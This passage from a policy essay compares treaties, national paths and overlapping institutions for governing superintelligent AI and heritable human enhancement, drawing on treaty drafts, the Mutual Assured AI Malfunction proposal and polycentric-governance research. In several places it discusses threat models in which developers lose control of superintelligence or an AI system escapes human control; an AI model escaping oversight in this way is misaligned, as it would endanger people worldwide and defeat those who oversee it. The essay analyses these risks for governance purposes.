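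The two designs would have very different effects on competition. Hausenloy and colleagues include a global halt in their plan, so they have to solve every problem that Scher and colleagues face and also run a laboratory. The partnership would be much easier to set up, but if it left existing companies free to continue, it could become just one more competitor.

Scher and colleagues reject a joint project, along with several other alternatives to their treaty. They think that no company, regulator or international body can currently make superintelligence safe. Whether a joint project would help depends on why AI might go wrong. If developers cut corners mainly because they fear losing to a rival, a single project could take the time it needed. But if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, a joint project might cause the same catastrophe a few years later.

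The best-known proposal for enhancement concerns distribution. In 2011 Allen Buchanan, Tony Cole and Robert Keohane proposed a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation. It would use prizes, grants and longer patents to reward inventors whose work benefits the poor. If the owner of an important invention restricted access to it, the institute could compensate the owner and license other producers to make it. Rueda Etxebarria cites the institute as a way to spread enhancement technologies around the world.

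Buchanan does not think leading countries should wait for the rest. He remarks, in a passage that Rueda Etxebarria quotes, that few people would forbid India to develop further until Ethiopia caught up. He would reduce inequality by speeding up the spread of useful inventions, leaving countries and companies free to decide what to invent. This would work well for a memory-enhancing drug, which other factories could copy cheaply, but less well for heritable editing. A licence would be of little use to a country without IVF clinics and trained embryologists, and if an edit turned out to be harmful after twenty years, its rapid spread would have harmed more people.

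## The case for national paths

Buchanan would let the leading countries go ahead without waiting for the rest. Many people want countries to keep that freedom for reasons that have little to do with spreading inventions. Some fear that a country that waits will end up under the control of one that didn't. Others care about self-government, patients who would die during a halt, or what a world authority might become. These concerns sometimes conflict, and a person can hold one while rejecting the others.

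### The country that waits

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularise the security argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He thought that AI roughly equal to humans at intellectual work could plausibly arrive by 2027, and that whoever then built superintelligence might be able to overpower everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and sets out its steps.

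The doctrine starts from the possibility that AI systems will take over the research that improves AI. A country's progress would then depend on how good its systems are, which would favour the leader. If one country is six months ahead of another when its systems begin to do a year's worth of research every month, it will have done the equivalent of six more years of work by the time the second country reaches the same point. The leader could then use its AI to design weapons, such as coordinated swarms of drones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's forces, or missile defences good enough to stop a nuclear counterattack. With these it could disarm its rivals with little harm to itself, shut down their AI programmes and keep its position indefinitely. If this is right, a country that agrees to a halt could lose its independence if any other country cheats.

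Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to secure a clear lead and only then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology, and in return the Americans would share the technology's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. He also thought a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety.

American officials have since been blunter about international control. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". On 26 September 2026, President Trump said the United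 States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*; Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

On the day of that vow, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The accord shows that a government can refuse international control and still ask for some caution at home, although companies may find a voluntary promise hard to keep when a competitor is catching up.

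China signed the Paris declaration, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But Chinese officials mainly ask for common standards and wider access to the technology, which would not require anyone to slow down. A month after Li's proposal, the State Council published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through China's industry, science and public services. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 also leaves each country free to set its own pace.

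Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They accept that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate the rest, and conclude that its rivals would act to stop it. A rival could plant spies, corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. Since every major power knows this, none should risk an open bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. To keep it stable, they want governments to state which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres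 away from cities, and let rivals see enough to be reassured.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A missile launch is unmistakable, while a decisive advance in AI might be a better algorithm that only a few engineers know about. A government might therefore start a war by sabotaging an ordinary commercial system, or wait until it is too late to stop a dangerous one. The proposal is also only partly national. No country would formally need another's consent, but each leading country's pace would depend on what its rivals would tolerate. Once governments agree on red lines and begin to inspect each other's data centres, their arrangement already has most of the elements of a treaty.

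Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more basic objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). The paper appeared shortly before *Superintelligence Strategy* and is aimed at people who want the United States to race. They grant that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, but argue that this is a reason not to race for it. A rival that expects to lose everything may attack first, and developers in a hurry are more likely to lose control of what they build. If the project succeeds, the few people in charge will have more power over their fellow citizens than any democracy could safely allow.

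Katzke and Futerman therefore think that governments face a trust dilemma, which is easier to escape than the prisoner's dilemma that Haiden describes. Each side would rather hold back if it is confident the other will too. For example, suppose two countries each score 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone scores 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* on average and racing 1 + 2*q*, so holding back is better whenever *q* is above one half. On these made-up numbers, a treaty could work without making cheating impossible, as long as it made each side more likely than not to hold back.

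This works only if leaders believe that racing alone is worse than a mutual halt. A president whose engineers say they can control superintelligence might score racing alone at 10, which brings back the harder form of the dilemma. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect dominance and people who expect extinction mostly agree about how powerful AI will become and how soon, but those who expect dominance assume that its operators will stay in charge. *Aligned to whom?* rejects that assumption and compares superintelligence to "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". It is a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If they are right, a country loses nothing by letting a rival go first, since both would die whichever built it first, and its security depends on persuading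 the rival to stop.

For enhancement the security argument is much weaker, because other governments would have time to respond before a rival's edited children grew up.

### Different peoples, different rules

Countries have disagreements about embryos that no experiment will settle. German law has protected embryos strictly since 1990, partly because of what German doctors did under the Nazis, while British law lets scientists study them for up to 14 days. A common rule would have to override one country's convictions or the other's. A common rule on enhancement would face the same problem. *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* (Gyngell, Bowman-Smart and Savulescu, 2019) notes that Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics thought heritable editing could be permissible even for some enhancements. In a South African exercise, *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome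 editing*, large majorities of the participants opposed editing for enhancement, and discussing it didn't change their minds, though some argued that intelligence was a special case because cleverer people would benefit everyone. An expert council and a discussion group don't represent whole nations, but two parliaments could plausibly differ as much.

*Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) explains how sovereignty hinders a global moratorium. International law treats states as equals with exclusive authority over their own territory, so with few exceptions none can impose its law on another. Countries may refuse to join a treaty, and most treaties let them leave. In some legal systems a treaty has no domestic force until the legislature passes a law to apply it, and if the legislature never does, other governments can do little. A moratorium would have to overcome these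 obstacles or become "another ineffectual political expression of intent".

Kaan and colleagues also point to the United Nations' Declaration on Human Cloning. Many countries that refused to support it already had scientists doing advanced research it would have affected. In other countries, religious views about cloning and embryo research drove the government's position. Kaan and colleagues expect similar divisions over genome editing and suspect that a treaty would be out of date by the time enough countries had ratified it.

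Rueda Etxebarria cites Kaan and colleagues as describing a conflict between a global moratorium and sovereignty, which is a little stronger than what they claim. A government that joins a moratorium is using its sovereignty, just as a person who signs a contract is using their freedom. Kaan and colleagues mainly object that a halt might not work, and they say much the same about national laws. They think legislators would fix a half-formed scientific consensus in law and then find it hard to change, while researchers would move to countries with looser rules. They would rather have scientists, clinics, journals and funders work out a non-binding consensus and revise it as the evidence changes. Leading medical journals already do something similar by refusing to publish researchers who don't follow common ethical standards. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* describes a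 weakness of such arrangements, which is that they depend on each country to put them into practice.

The best reply to the argument from self-government is that one country's decision often affects another. The British specialists whom Rosemann and colleagues interviewed worried about patients travelling abroad. They also expected some foreign clinics to act out of vanity or for profit, and to keep quiet about miscarriages and other bad results, so doctors elsewhere would not learn from them. A senior IVF doctor pointed out that the National Health Service would have to provide follow-up and care for a child who was edited abroad and then came home to Britain. British voters would then be paying for the results of another country's decision, in which they had no say.

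This reply limits the argument without defeating it. A narrow standard on safety and record-keeping would address much of it, and many decisions about AI are purely domestic. The European Union forbids employers to use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but Brazil could allow it without making anyone in Europe worse off. Self-government has never included a right to put foreigners' lives at serious risk, however, and an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger all of them. In many countries, moreover, the people have never had a chance to decide. When an unelected government sets the rules for embryos, leaving the matter to that country protects the rulers' choice, which the people may not share.

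### Lives lost to delay

In 2015 Chinese scientists published the first attempt to edit human embryos with CRISPR. They used embryos that an extra sperm had fertilised, which could never have become babies, but several prominent researchers still called for such work to stop. Savulescu, Pugh and colleagues (2015) replied in *The moral imperative to continue gene editing research on human embryos* that stopping would be wrong. About 6% of babies, nearly 8 million a year, have a serious birth defect that is at least partly genetic. Deaths from chronic disease before the age of 70 make up 35% of all deaths. Savulescu and colleagues argue that someone who deliberately holds back research that could save these people is morally responsible for the deaths that follow.

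Embryo selection can't do the same job, according to Savulescu and colleagues. It works well for a disease caused by a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. But many genes contribute to schizophrenia, and a couple might have to produce hundreds of thousands of embryos to find one with a favourable version of every gene.

They give little weight to the worry that editing could have unpredictable effects on future generations, because the internet and mobile phones had such effects too and nobody thinks those technologies should have been banned for it. Early embryo testing removed two cells from an eight-cell embryo, which might have been disastrous but turned out to be safe. The comparison with phones and the internet is imperfect, because parents can pass a faulty edit on to their children.

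One argument for national paths is that if countries must agree before any of them proceeds, patients everywhere have to wait for the most reluctant government. Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 without waiting for others, and ten years later doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born after the procedure. The American spending rider still blocks the same technique. If Britain had needed American consent, those families would presumably still be waiting.

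But Savulescu and colleagues are defending research, and the main proposals for a halt would still allow most of it. The moratorium that Lander and colleagues suggested covers only pregnancies. Savulescu and colleagues agree that it would be "highly unethical" to bring an edited embryo to term before the technique is safe, and they say that if enhancement is the worry, governments should ban that use rather than the research. A worldwide rule that allowed laboratory work and forbade enhancement would therefore be compatible with almost everything in their article. Gyngell and colleagues think that many uses of genome editing, not only the research, will be moral imperatives, so a long clinical halt is harder to reconcile with their view.

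The 8 million figure shows the size of the problem rather than how much of it heritable editing could prevent. A doctor can edit an embryo only if it is in the laboratory, and fewer than one in a hundred babies are conceived by IVF. Most parents of a child with a birth defect had no warning. Editing could reach all these children only if nearly everyone stopped conceiving naturally, so in its early years a delay would lead to far fewer deaths than one might infer from the figure.

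Delay could do much more harm in the case of AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could one day prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. But with about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out future generations, which would make extinction look worse if counted. On this reasoning, whether to accept a year's delay depends on whether developers would learn enough in that time to make superintelligence noticeably safer.

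### A tyranny with no neighbours

The economist Bryan Caplan worries about what would happen if coordination succeeded too well. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he treats totalitarianism as a danger of the same kind as nuclear war or an engineered plague. On the economics website Econlib (2008), he quotes his own estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He acknowledges that this involves a lot of guesswork.

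Caplan starts from the fact that totalitarian states have not lasted long. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he says their problem is succession, because a regime survives its founder only if the next leaders believe in it as firmly as he did. A regime with free neighbours must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and those who see how the neighbours live may lose their faith. A regime that ruled the whole world would not have this problem. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger, and any technology that solves the succession problem the great technological one. Enhancement could be such a technology, since a dictator who didn't age would need no successor.

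A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy adds that free countries can also overthrow a tyranny directly, as the Allies did in Germany. Under a world government, there would be no other country to intervene or to move to. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who supports globalisation, values separate countries because people can "vote with their feet" against a bad government by moving to a better one. He also expects democracy to work worse on a world scale, because one vote among billions would almost never matter and voters would have even less reason than they do now to learn about the issues.

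Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the most serious challenge to this view. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or mixed, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. The bomb made from heated sand, mentioned earlier, is an example. If anyone could make one, a few people somewhere would, and no country could protect itself just by governing its own citizens well. Bostrom argues that such a world would need extremely effective policing to stop individuals and effective global governance to stop states. Caplan relies on independent countries for protection, but in that world they would be part of the danger.

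Bostrom's claim is conditional, and readers disagree about how much he means to conclude from it. In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter complains that the essay treats Bostrom as an advocate of global surveillance when he was only analysing it. The commenter also notes that very good vaccines or protective equipment might deal with a dangerous biotechnology without surveillance. Nobody knows whether there is a black ball in the urn. A permanent world authority would be a lot to accept in exchange for protection against something that may not exist, especially if Caplan's 5% is anywhere near right.

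People who want an AI treaty mostly reply that they are not asking for that. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, points out that governments already ban dangerous things, including chemical weapons, and that treaties on nuclear arms did not lead to totalitarianism. The proposed ban would apply to governments as well as companies. It need not intrude on ordinary people, because training a leading model still takes vast amounts of specialised hardware and electricity.

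This is a good reply for now, but it depends on the technology. According to the same page, someone might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years, and governments should prevent the progress in chips and algorithms that would make this possible. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts some research as well as large training runs. Policing what computer scientists may think about and publish is quite different from policing a few hundred data centres, and it might become a bigger task if the halt lasted for decades. Even so, the treaty would leave nearly two hundred governments with their own armies, courts and borders, and dissidents would still have somewhere to flee. Caplan's objection is therefore strong against Haiden's world state but much weaker against a treaty on one technology, and it barely applies to a five-year pause in fertility clinics.

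The fear of world tyranny is also hard to reconcile with the argument for racing. If the first country to build superintelligence could disarm everyone else, separate national paths would still lead to a single world power, one that nobody had voted for. Hendrycks and his co-authors, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, warn that such a state could use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Anyone who takes Caplan seriously and believes a decisive lead is possible has a strong reason to want an agreement before any country gains one.

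### Would countries compete anyway?

William Gardner argued in *Can Human Genetic Enhancement Be Prohibited?* (1995) that a ban on enhancement would be unstable, so the debate over whether to permit it might not matter much. Parents compete to raise able children, and countries compete for skilled workers. Once some of them begin to use enhancement, the rest have more reason to follow and less reason to defend the ban.

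Haiden describes how a ban on research might fail by accident, for instance if a new migraine treatment also sharpened memory. People would then challenge the ban on using it, since the benefit would be obvious. If the law allowed enhancement but let everyone refuse, few would refuse, because their children would fall behind at school and they themselves would struggle to find work. Regulators would have to keep finding new ways to catch people who evaded the rules.

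Whether one breach would destroy a worldwide ban depends on how the other countries react. Suppose ten countries all prohibit enhancement. One will break the ban whatever happens, a second will follow once one country has broken it, a third once two have, and so on until the ban has collapsed everywhere. But if the second country would follow only after two breaches, the other nine countries all keep the ban. An agreement that offered the second country some help or reassurance could therefore prevent the collapse.

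The record since 1995 doesn't settle the matter, because countries have so far given up almost nothing by banning heritable editing. Embryo selection is a slightly better test. American companies now sell parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence, and so far governments have not obviously begun to compete over it. The likely gains are small, however, and a much larger gain might change minds quickly. *The inevitability of genetic enhancement technologies* (Robert and Baylis, 2004) also argued that enhancement was coming, but because people see themselves as masters of their own evolution. People have given up such views of themselves before, so enhancement may be less inevitable than this argument suggests.

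Even if Gardner is right, it doesn't follow that countries should govern these technologies separately. Haiden accepts that states compete and concludes that they need a world government. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetic Enhancement as Mutually Assured Destruction* predicts a genetic arms race, compares it to the one that produced more than 30,000 nuclear warheads, and calls for global standards. If every country would be better off without the contest, each country's temptation to join it is a reason to seek an agreement.

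A defender of national paths needs a further argument to turn the prediction into a justification. One possible argument is that the contest would do good. This is fairly plausible for intelligence or resistance to disease, because a country gains when its neighbours invent more medicines, but implausible for height, where one person's advantage is another's disadvantage. Another is that a ban is sure to fail and that attempting one would do harm, perhaps by driving clinics underground and leaving the strictest countries behind. Gardner's argument supports the claim that a ban would fail, but not that attempting one would do harm.

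A country that rejected enhancement would also find its own path difficult. Quartz's *The designer baby debate could start a war* considers the position of such a country's leader. Citizens can go abroad for what the law forbids at home, so to keep the population unaltered, the government would have to bar entry to enhanced people and to women pregnant with altered embryos. Border guards would need to test travellers' DNA, and perhaps their pregnancies. A government unwilling to do that to its own citizens would have to persuade its neighbours to change their rules.

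## The case for several overlapping arrangements

A country that wants its neighbours to change their rules can agree on standards with a few of them, exchange safety data with others, and keep control of everything else, without waiting for a global treaty. Some writers on AI and genome editing think governments should mostly work this way, and that they don't have to choose between one decision for the world and a separate one for each country.

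### Many centres of decision

The idea comes from research on city government. In the 1950s many scholars thought American and European cities were chaotic because so many public bodies of different sizes operated in them. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied that such a city could work well, much as a market with many firms does. They called it polycentric, meaning it has many centres of decision. Ostrom later defined a polycentric order as one whose parts act independently and adjust to one another "within a general system of rules".

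In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, his wife, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009), extended the idea to global problems. The usual theory predicts that nobody will contribute to something they will enjoy anyway. If everyone else cuts emissions, a country gets a stable climate without cutting its own, so it won't act unless a higher authority compels it. Haiden's argument for a world state follows the same logic. Ostrom and her colleagues compared the theory with field studies and laboratory experiments and found that it often failed. Some people free-rode, but a surprisingly large number cooperated.

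Elinor Ostrom expects cooperation when many of those affected agree that they must change, they have reliable and frequent information, they know who else has promised to change and that someone is checking, and at least some of them can talk to each other. The fishers of Alanya met all these conditions. The American and Chinese governments meet few of them on AI, since neither can see most of what the other's laboratories are doing.

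Ostrom gives several reasons not to wait for a single global solution to climate change. Governments had failed for decades to agree on one, and large authorities also make large mistakes. Canada's fisheries department relied on a flawed model of how cod stocks recover. When Newfoundland fishers warned in the late 1980s that the cod would soon collapse, officials assured them that the model was right, but the stocks collapsed in 1992. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and some began to produce the gas just to destroy it. Buyers paid more than €4.7 billion for reductions that should have cost about €100 million. Ostrom adds that smaller units of government have also had disasters, and that the world still needs global climate policies.

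Her most important reason is that much of the benefit of acting on climate change is local. A family that insulates its house saves money, and a city that burns less fuel has cleaner air. The same is partly true of AI and human enhancement. A company that tests its AI carefully gets a more reliable product, and a hospital that keeps good records of gene-edited patients can treat them better. But a country that gives up a powerful AI system takes the whole loss itself, while the added safety is spread across the world. Her argument therefore supports local action on ordinary safety much better than it supports a voluntary halt.

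### What earlier institutions suggest

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of international institutions to examine whether AI needs a single global body. World trade largely has one, the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

A central body has more power than several separate ones. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with it. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and countries didn't agree to phase those down until 2016. A single body is also cheaper to take part in, which matters most to poor countries and campaign groups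 that can't send someone to every meeting.

Central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Central bodies can also be vulnerable, because companies that want to influence the rules have only one institution to lobby, and if it fails, everything it handles fails together. Having many institutions may not prevent this, since powerful lobbies can afford to attend every forum. There is also a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement left out most binding obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval.

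In a scattered system, governments and campaigners can take an issue to another forum when the first makes little progress, as they did to get a treaty banning landmines. But rich countries used the same tactic to move talks on intellectual property out of a United Nations body that was more sympathetic to developing countries. Separate agreements also sometimes merge on their own. The WTO grew out of a collection of earlier trade treaties, though that took decades.

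Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than whether there is one. A badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would stand in the way of better attempts. They suggest that governments could centralise only a few high-risk issues while researchers monitor whether the existing bodies contradict one another, work together, and move to fill gaps. One gap they named was AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Six years later, the existing bodies still do not appear to have filled that gap, which concerns the most dangerous issue.

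Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, also prefer to improve the present system, despite its poor record. They report that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice. But they think strengthening existing institutions and the links between them is more realistic than founding a powerful new one, because AI is central to the rivalry between states.

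The most enthusiastic case comes from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited". AI changes quickly and raises many kinds of problems, and they doubt that any one government or body could have the expertise to deal with them all. They would rather have a network of networks that includes national safety institutes, standards bodies, groups such as the G7, and the United Nations. Some of these would duplicate each other's work, but the overlap provides backup when one fails and lets people compare approaches.

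Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body. Several loosely connected organisations set the technical standards that let computers exchange data. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that AI raises much broader questions, and that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet afterwards. The incentives also differ, because an operator that ignores the internet's common standards cuts itself off from everyone else, while a company that ignores an AI safety standard may get ahead of its competitors. The internet is therefore a good precedent for common file formats and test methods, but a poor one for any rule that companies would profit from breaking.

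### Sorting the questions

Governments can ask which questions need international rules instead of choosing one level for everything. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Oxford Martin School, uses four factors that give states a reason to cooperate.

- **Cross-border externalities:** one country's activity harms or benefits people in another.
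- **Regulatory arbitrage:** companies or customers escape strict rules by going somewhere laxer.
- **Uneven governance capacity:** some governments lack the experts or money to oversee the technology.
- **Interoperability:** rules and systems in different countries have to work together.

The article *AI regulation* describes how arbitrage can push a government to regulate beyond its borders. When a government regulates technology companies at home, they either comply or look for a way around the rules, for instance by moving. If too many escape, the government must either tolerate this or extend its rules abroad.

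Interoperability may require less of countries than the other factors. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives as examples common definitions and mutual recognition of regulatory approaches. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) adds that different institutions can achieve similar results. For example, the European Union uses law to reduce bias in AI, while the south-east Asian group ASEAN uses voluntary standards and notices to users. Researchers would have to measure whether the results are similar, since a voluntary standard may change little in practice.

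Dennis and colleagues applied the factors to nine areas of AI policy and found strong benefits from international governance in five: overseeing the companies that provide computing power, tracing where online content came from, testing models, monitoring incidents, and setting procedures for managing risk. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias. The Centre for Future Generations, in its identically titled summary, concludes that governments should handle these four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

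The place of chips in this list is striking because the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted depends on monitoring them. The list and the treaty may still be compatible, since the factors describe why states would want to cooperate on the policies they have now, while Scher and colleagues ask what it would take to stop superintelligence. A government that adopted their goal would probably have to move chips into the first group. Governments can therefore use the sorting to set priorities, but they must decide separately how much danger to accept.

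### Common goals and local rules for genome editing

The most developed version of this approach for enhancement is experimentalist governance, which Xue and Shang (2022), in *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, recommend for heritable editing. "Experimentalist" here means learning from practice, and a country can take part without allowing any editing.

Countries begin by agreeing on broad goals. One might be that clinics start a pregnancy with an edited embryo only when there is good evidence that this is safe. Each country then has its own targets for meeting the goals. Britain, which already licenses its fertility clinics, could add checks to its inspections, while a country with no fertility regulator might start by making clinics register. Governments report regularly on what they have done, and specialists from other countries evaluate the reports. They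 might ask why a country with forty IVF clinics had inspected only three. Every few years the countries revise the common goals based on what they have learned and repeat the process.

This suits a subject on which countries' laws and convictions differ, because they have to agree only on the goals. But as with the Paris Agreement, under which countries also set their own targets and report on them, other countries can embarrass a government that misses its targets but can't make it meet them. Xue and Shang expect people to misuse editing in countries with lax rules. Perhaps for that reason, they also suggest a new declaration, or an addition to an existing agreement such as the Biological Weapons Convention, that would bind the states that joined. The most important question would also take a long time to answer, since nobody can report on the health of edited people at sixty until some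 of them have reached that age.

*Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* proposes three kinds of coordination that would not require countries to have the same laws. First, countries would link their registers of research and clinical trials so that risky work could not easily go unnoticed. Second, they would agree on some basic principles and on which practices to prohibit or tightly restrict, even if the details of their laws differed. Third, national regulators would exchange evidence, safety warnings and experience of enforcement.

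This last kind could be useful soon. Regulators familiar with the original form of CRISPR know to look for large deletions and rearranged chromosomes, which can occur when it cuts both strands of DNA. Base editing makes such damage less likely, but it can change DNA letters next to the intended one. If a Japanese agency found that its usual tests missed these errors, it could tell the other agencies, which could then change their own tests without waiting for their parliaments to act.

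Registers are harder to rely on because a scientist who plans to break the rules has no reason to register. Funders and journals can help by requiring registration before they fund or publish research. A private clinic that wants neither funding nor publication could still ignore this requirement, so a government has to be willing to punish it.

### A drug, an embryo and an AI model

Dennis and colleagues devised their factors for AI. The table below also applies them to a hypothetical drug that improves healthy people's memory and to heritable editing, with the training of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) for comparison. The ratings are rough and were made for this report, not by Dennis and colleagues.

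| Factor | Memory drug | Heritable editing | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm across borders | Low | Low at first, possibly high over generations | High |
| Escape to laxer countries | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Uneven capacity to regulate | Medium | High | High |
| Need for compatible rules | Medium | Medium for laws, high for medical records | High |

The drug mostly affects the person who takes it. People could order it from abroad, but they would have to keep ordering it, which gives customs officers and doctors many chances to intervene. Small countries may not be able to test it themselves, but they can use other countries' trial results. These ratings suggest that each country should decide for itself whether to allow the drug, and that countries should share reports of side effects.

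A national ban is easy to escape because parents who want an edited child need to go abroad only once. Many countries have IVF clinics but few officials who could judge whether an edit is safe. A doctor treating the child years later, perhaps in another country, would need to know exactly what the clinic had changed. These factors support the narrow standard on safety and record-keeping described earlier. They give much less reason for countries to decide jointly which traits parents may choose, at least while edited births are few.

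For frontier AI, nearly all the considerations favour international rules. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that harm across borders is built into the way companies supply AI and is likely to become more frequent and severe. A developer can rent computing power in another country, although the largest data centres take years to build and are difficult to move. Few governments have staff who can test a leading model. A company that offers the same model in fifty countries would also prefer to pass one set of tests. Most of the policies these considerations support are in Dennis and colleagues' first group, such as shared tests, incident reports and oversight of computing providers.

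None of the four factors directly measures how bad the harm could be or whether anyone could reverse it. An AI system that leaks foreigners' private messages and one that escapes human control both cause harm across borders. To decide how strict a common rule should be, governments also need to ask what would happen if one country ignored it.

### When one country can harm everyone

The hardest objection to overlapping arrangements is that, for some dangers, one country that refuses to take part can leave all the others unsafe. If twenty countries produce equal amounts of greenhouse gas and nineteen of them halve their emissions, the total falls by 47.5%, and the world is much better off despite the country that refused. But if twenty countries could each build an AI system that nobody can control, and one does, the other nineteen have gained some time but no lasting safety by holding back.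 The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, since the country that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

Even for climate change, the results of a polycentric approach have been disappointing. *A Polycentric Approach to Global Climate Governance* describes a system with many participants and little coordination, and says collective action was still too weak to keep warming well below 2°C. United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* warns that international, national and industry rules for AI are diverging, which could start a race to the bottom.

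Supporters of overlapping arrangements can reply that their proposals allow for common rules. Vincent Ostrom's definition includes a general system of rules, and Cihon and colleagues allow for a central body that covers only the most dangerous uses of AI. Countries could agree on a strict worldwide rule against building uncontrollable systems and still make their own rules about facial recognition or AI in schools. A single treaty for everything would not prevent defection either, since countries can refuse to join.

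They can also point out that few countries can defect at present. Roberts and colleagues think that an agreement among China, the European Union and the United States may be enough to reduce the main risks, because so few places can develop advanced AI. Kerry and colleagues similarly suggest building coalitions outwards in concentric circles. They think no wider agreement on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree. But Roberts and colleagues also found little consensus among the three about what to do, and more countries will be able to defect if training powerful systems becomes cheaper.

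The outer circles could put pressure on countries that stay out. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests certifying whole jurisdictions. Each country could organise its oversight as it liked, provided it met the common standard. If certified countries refused to sell advanced chips to uncertified ones or buy AI services from them, staying out would become expensive. But the certificates would have to be reliable. Ostrom cites a study of 93 randomly chosen Kyoto projects, which found that most of the consultants who approved the carbon savings lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each case.

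Trade pressure also works poorly against a large country that makes its own chips and has many customers at home. Some proposals avoid this difficulty by leaving such countries out. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a polycentric system for AI with elaborate checks and balances, but only for liberal democracies, and treats authoritarian states as a separate inquiry. That is reasonable for questions such as who may use AI to screen job applicants. But checks and balances at home would not protect the democracies from an uncontrollable AI system built elsewhere.

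The reply therefore works only if it accepts much of the case for a coordinated path. If one country could cause a catastrophe, the few countries able to do so must all follow the same rule on that point, with no room to experiment. Most other questions about AI don't carry this risk, and neither does heritable editing in its early decades, when a reckless clinic would harm its own patients and their children but could not endanger everyone. Supporters of overlapping arrangements would also have to give up their preference for letting institutions grow together gradually. The trade treaties took nearly half a century to become the WTO, but AI may be able to automate its own research within a few years, according to forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite.

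## Do parallel national experiments waste effort or produce knowledge?

On most questions, one country's failure would not endanger everyone, so countries could safely try different answers. Supporters of a coordinated path object that this is wasteful, because twenty governments may pay twenty teams to do what one team could do. Supporters of national paths reply that twenty attempts are more likely than one to produce a good answer. Both can be right, because the word "duplication" covers very different activities.

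### Repeating, checking and exploring

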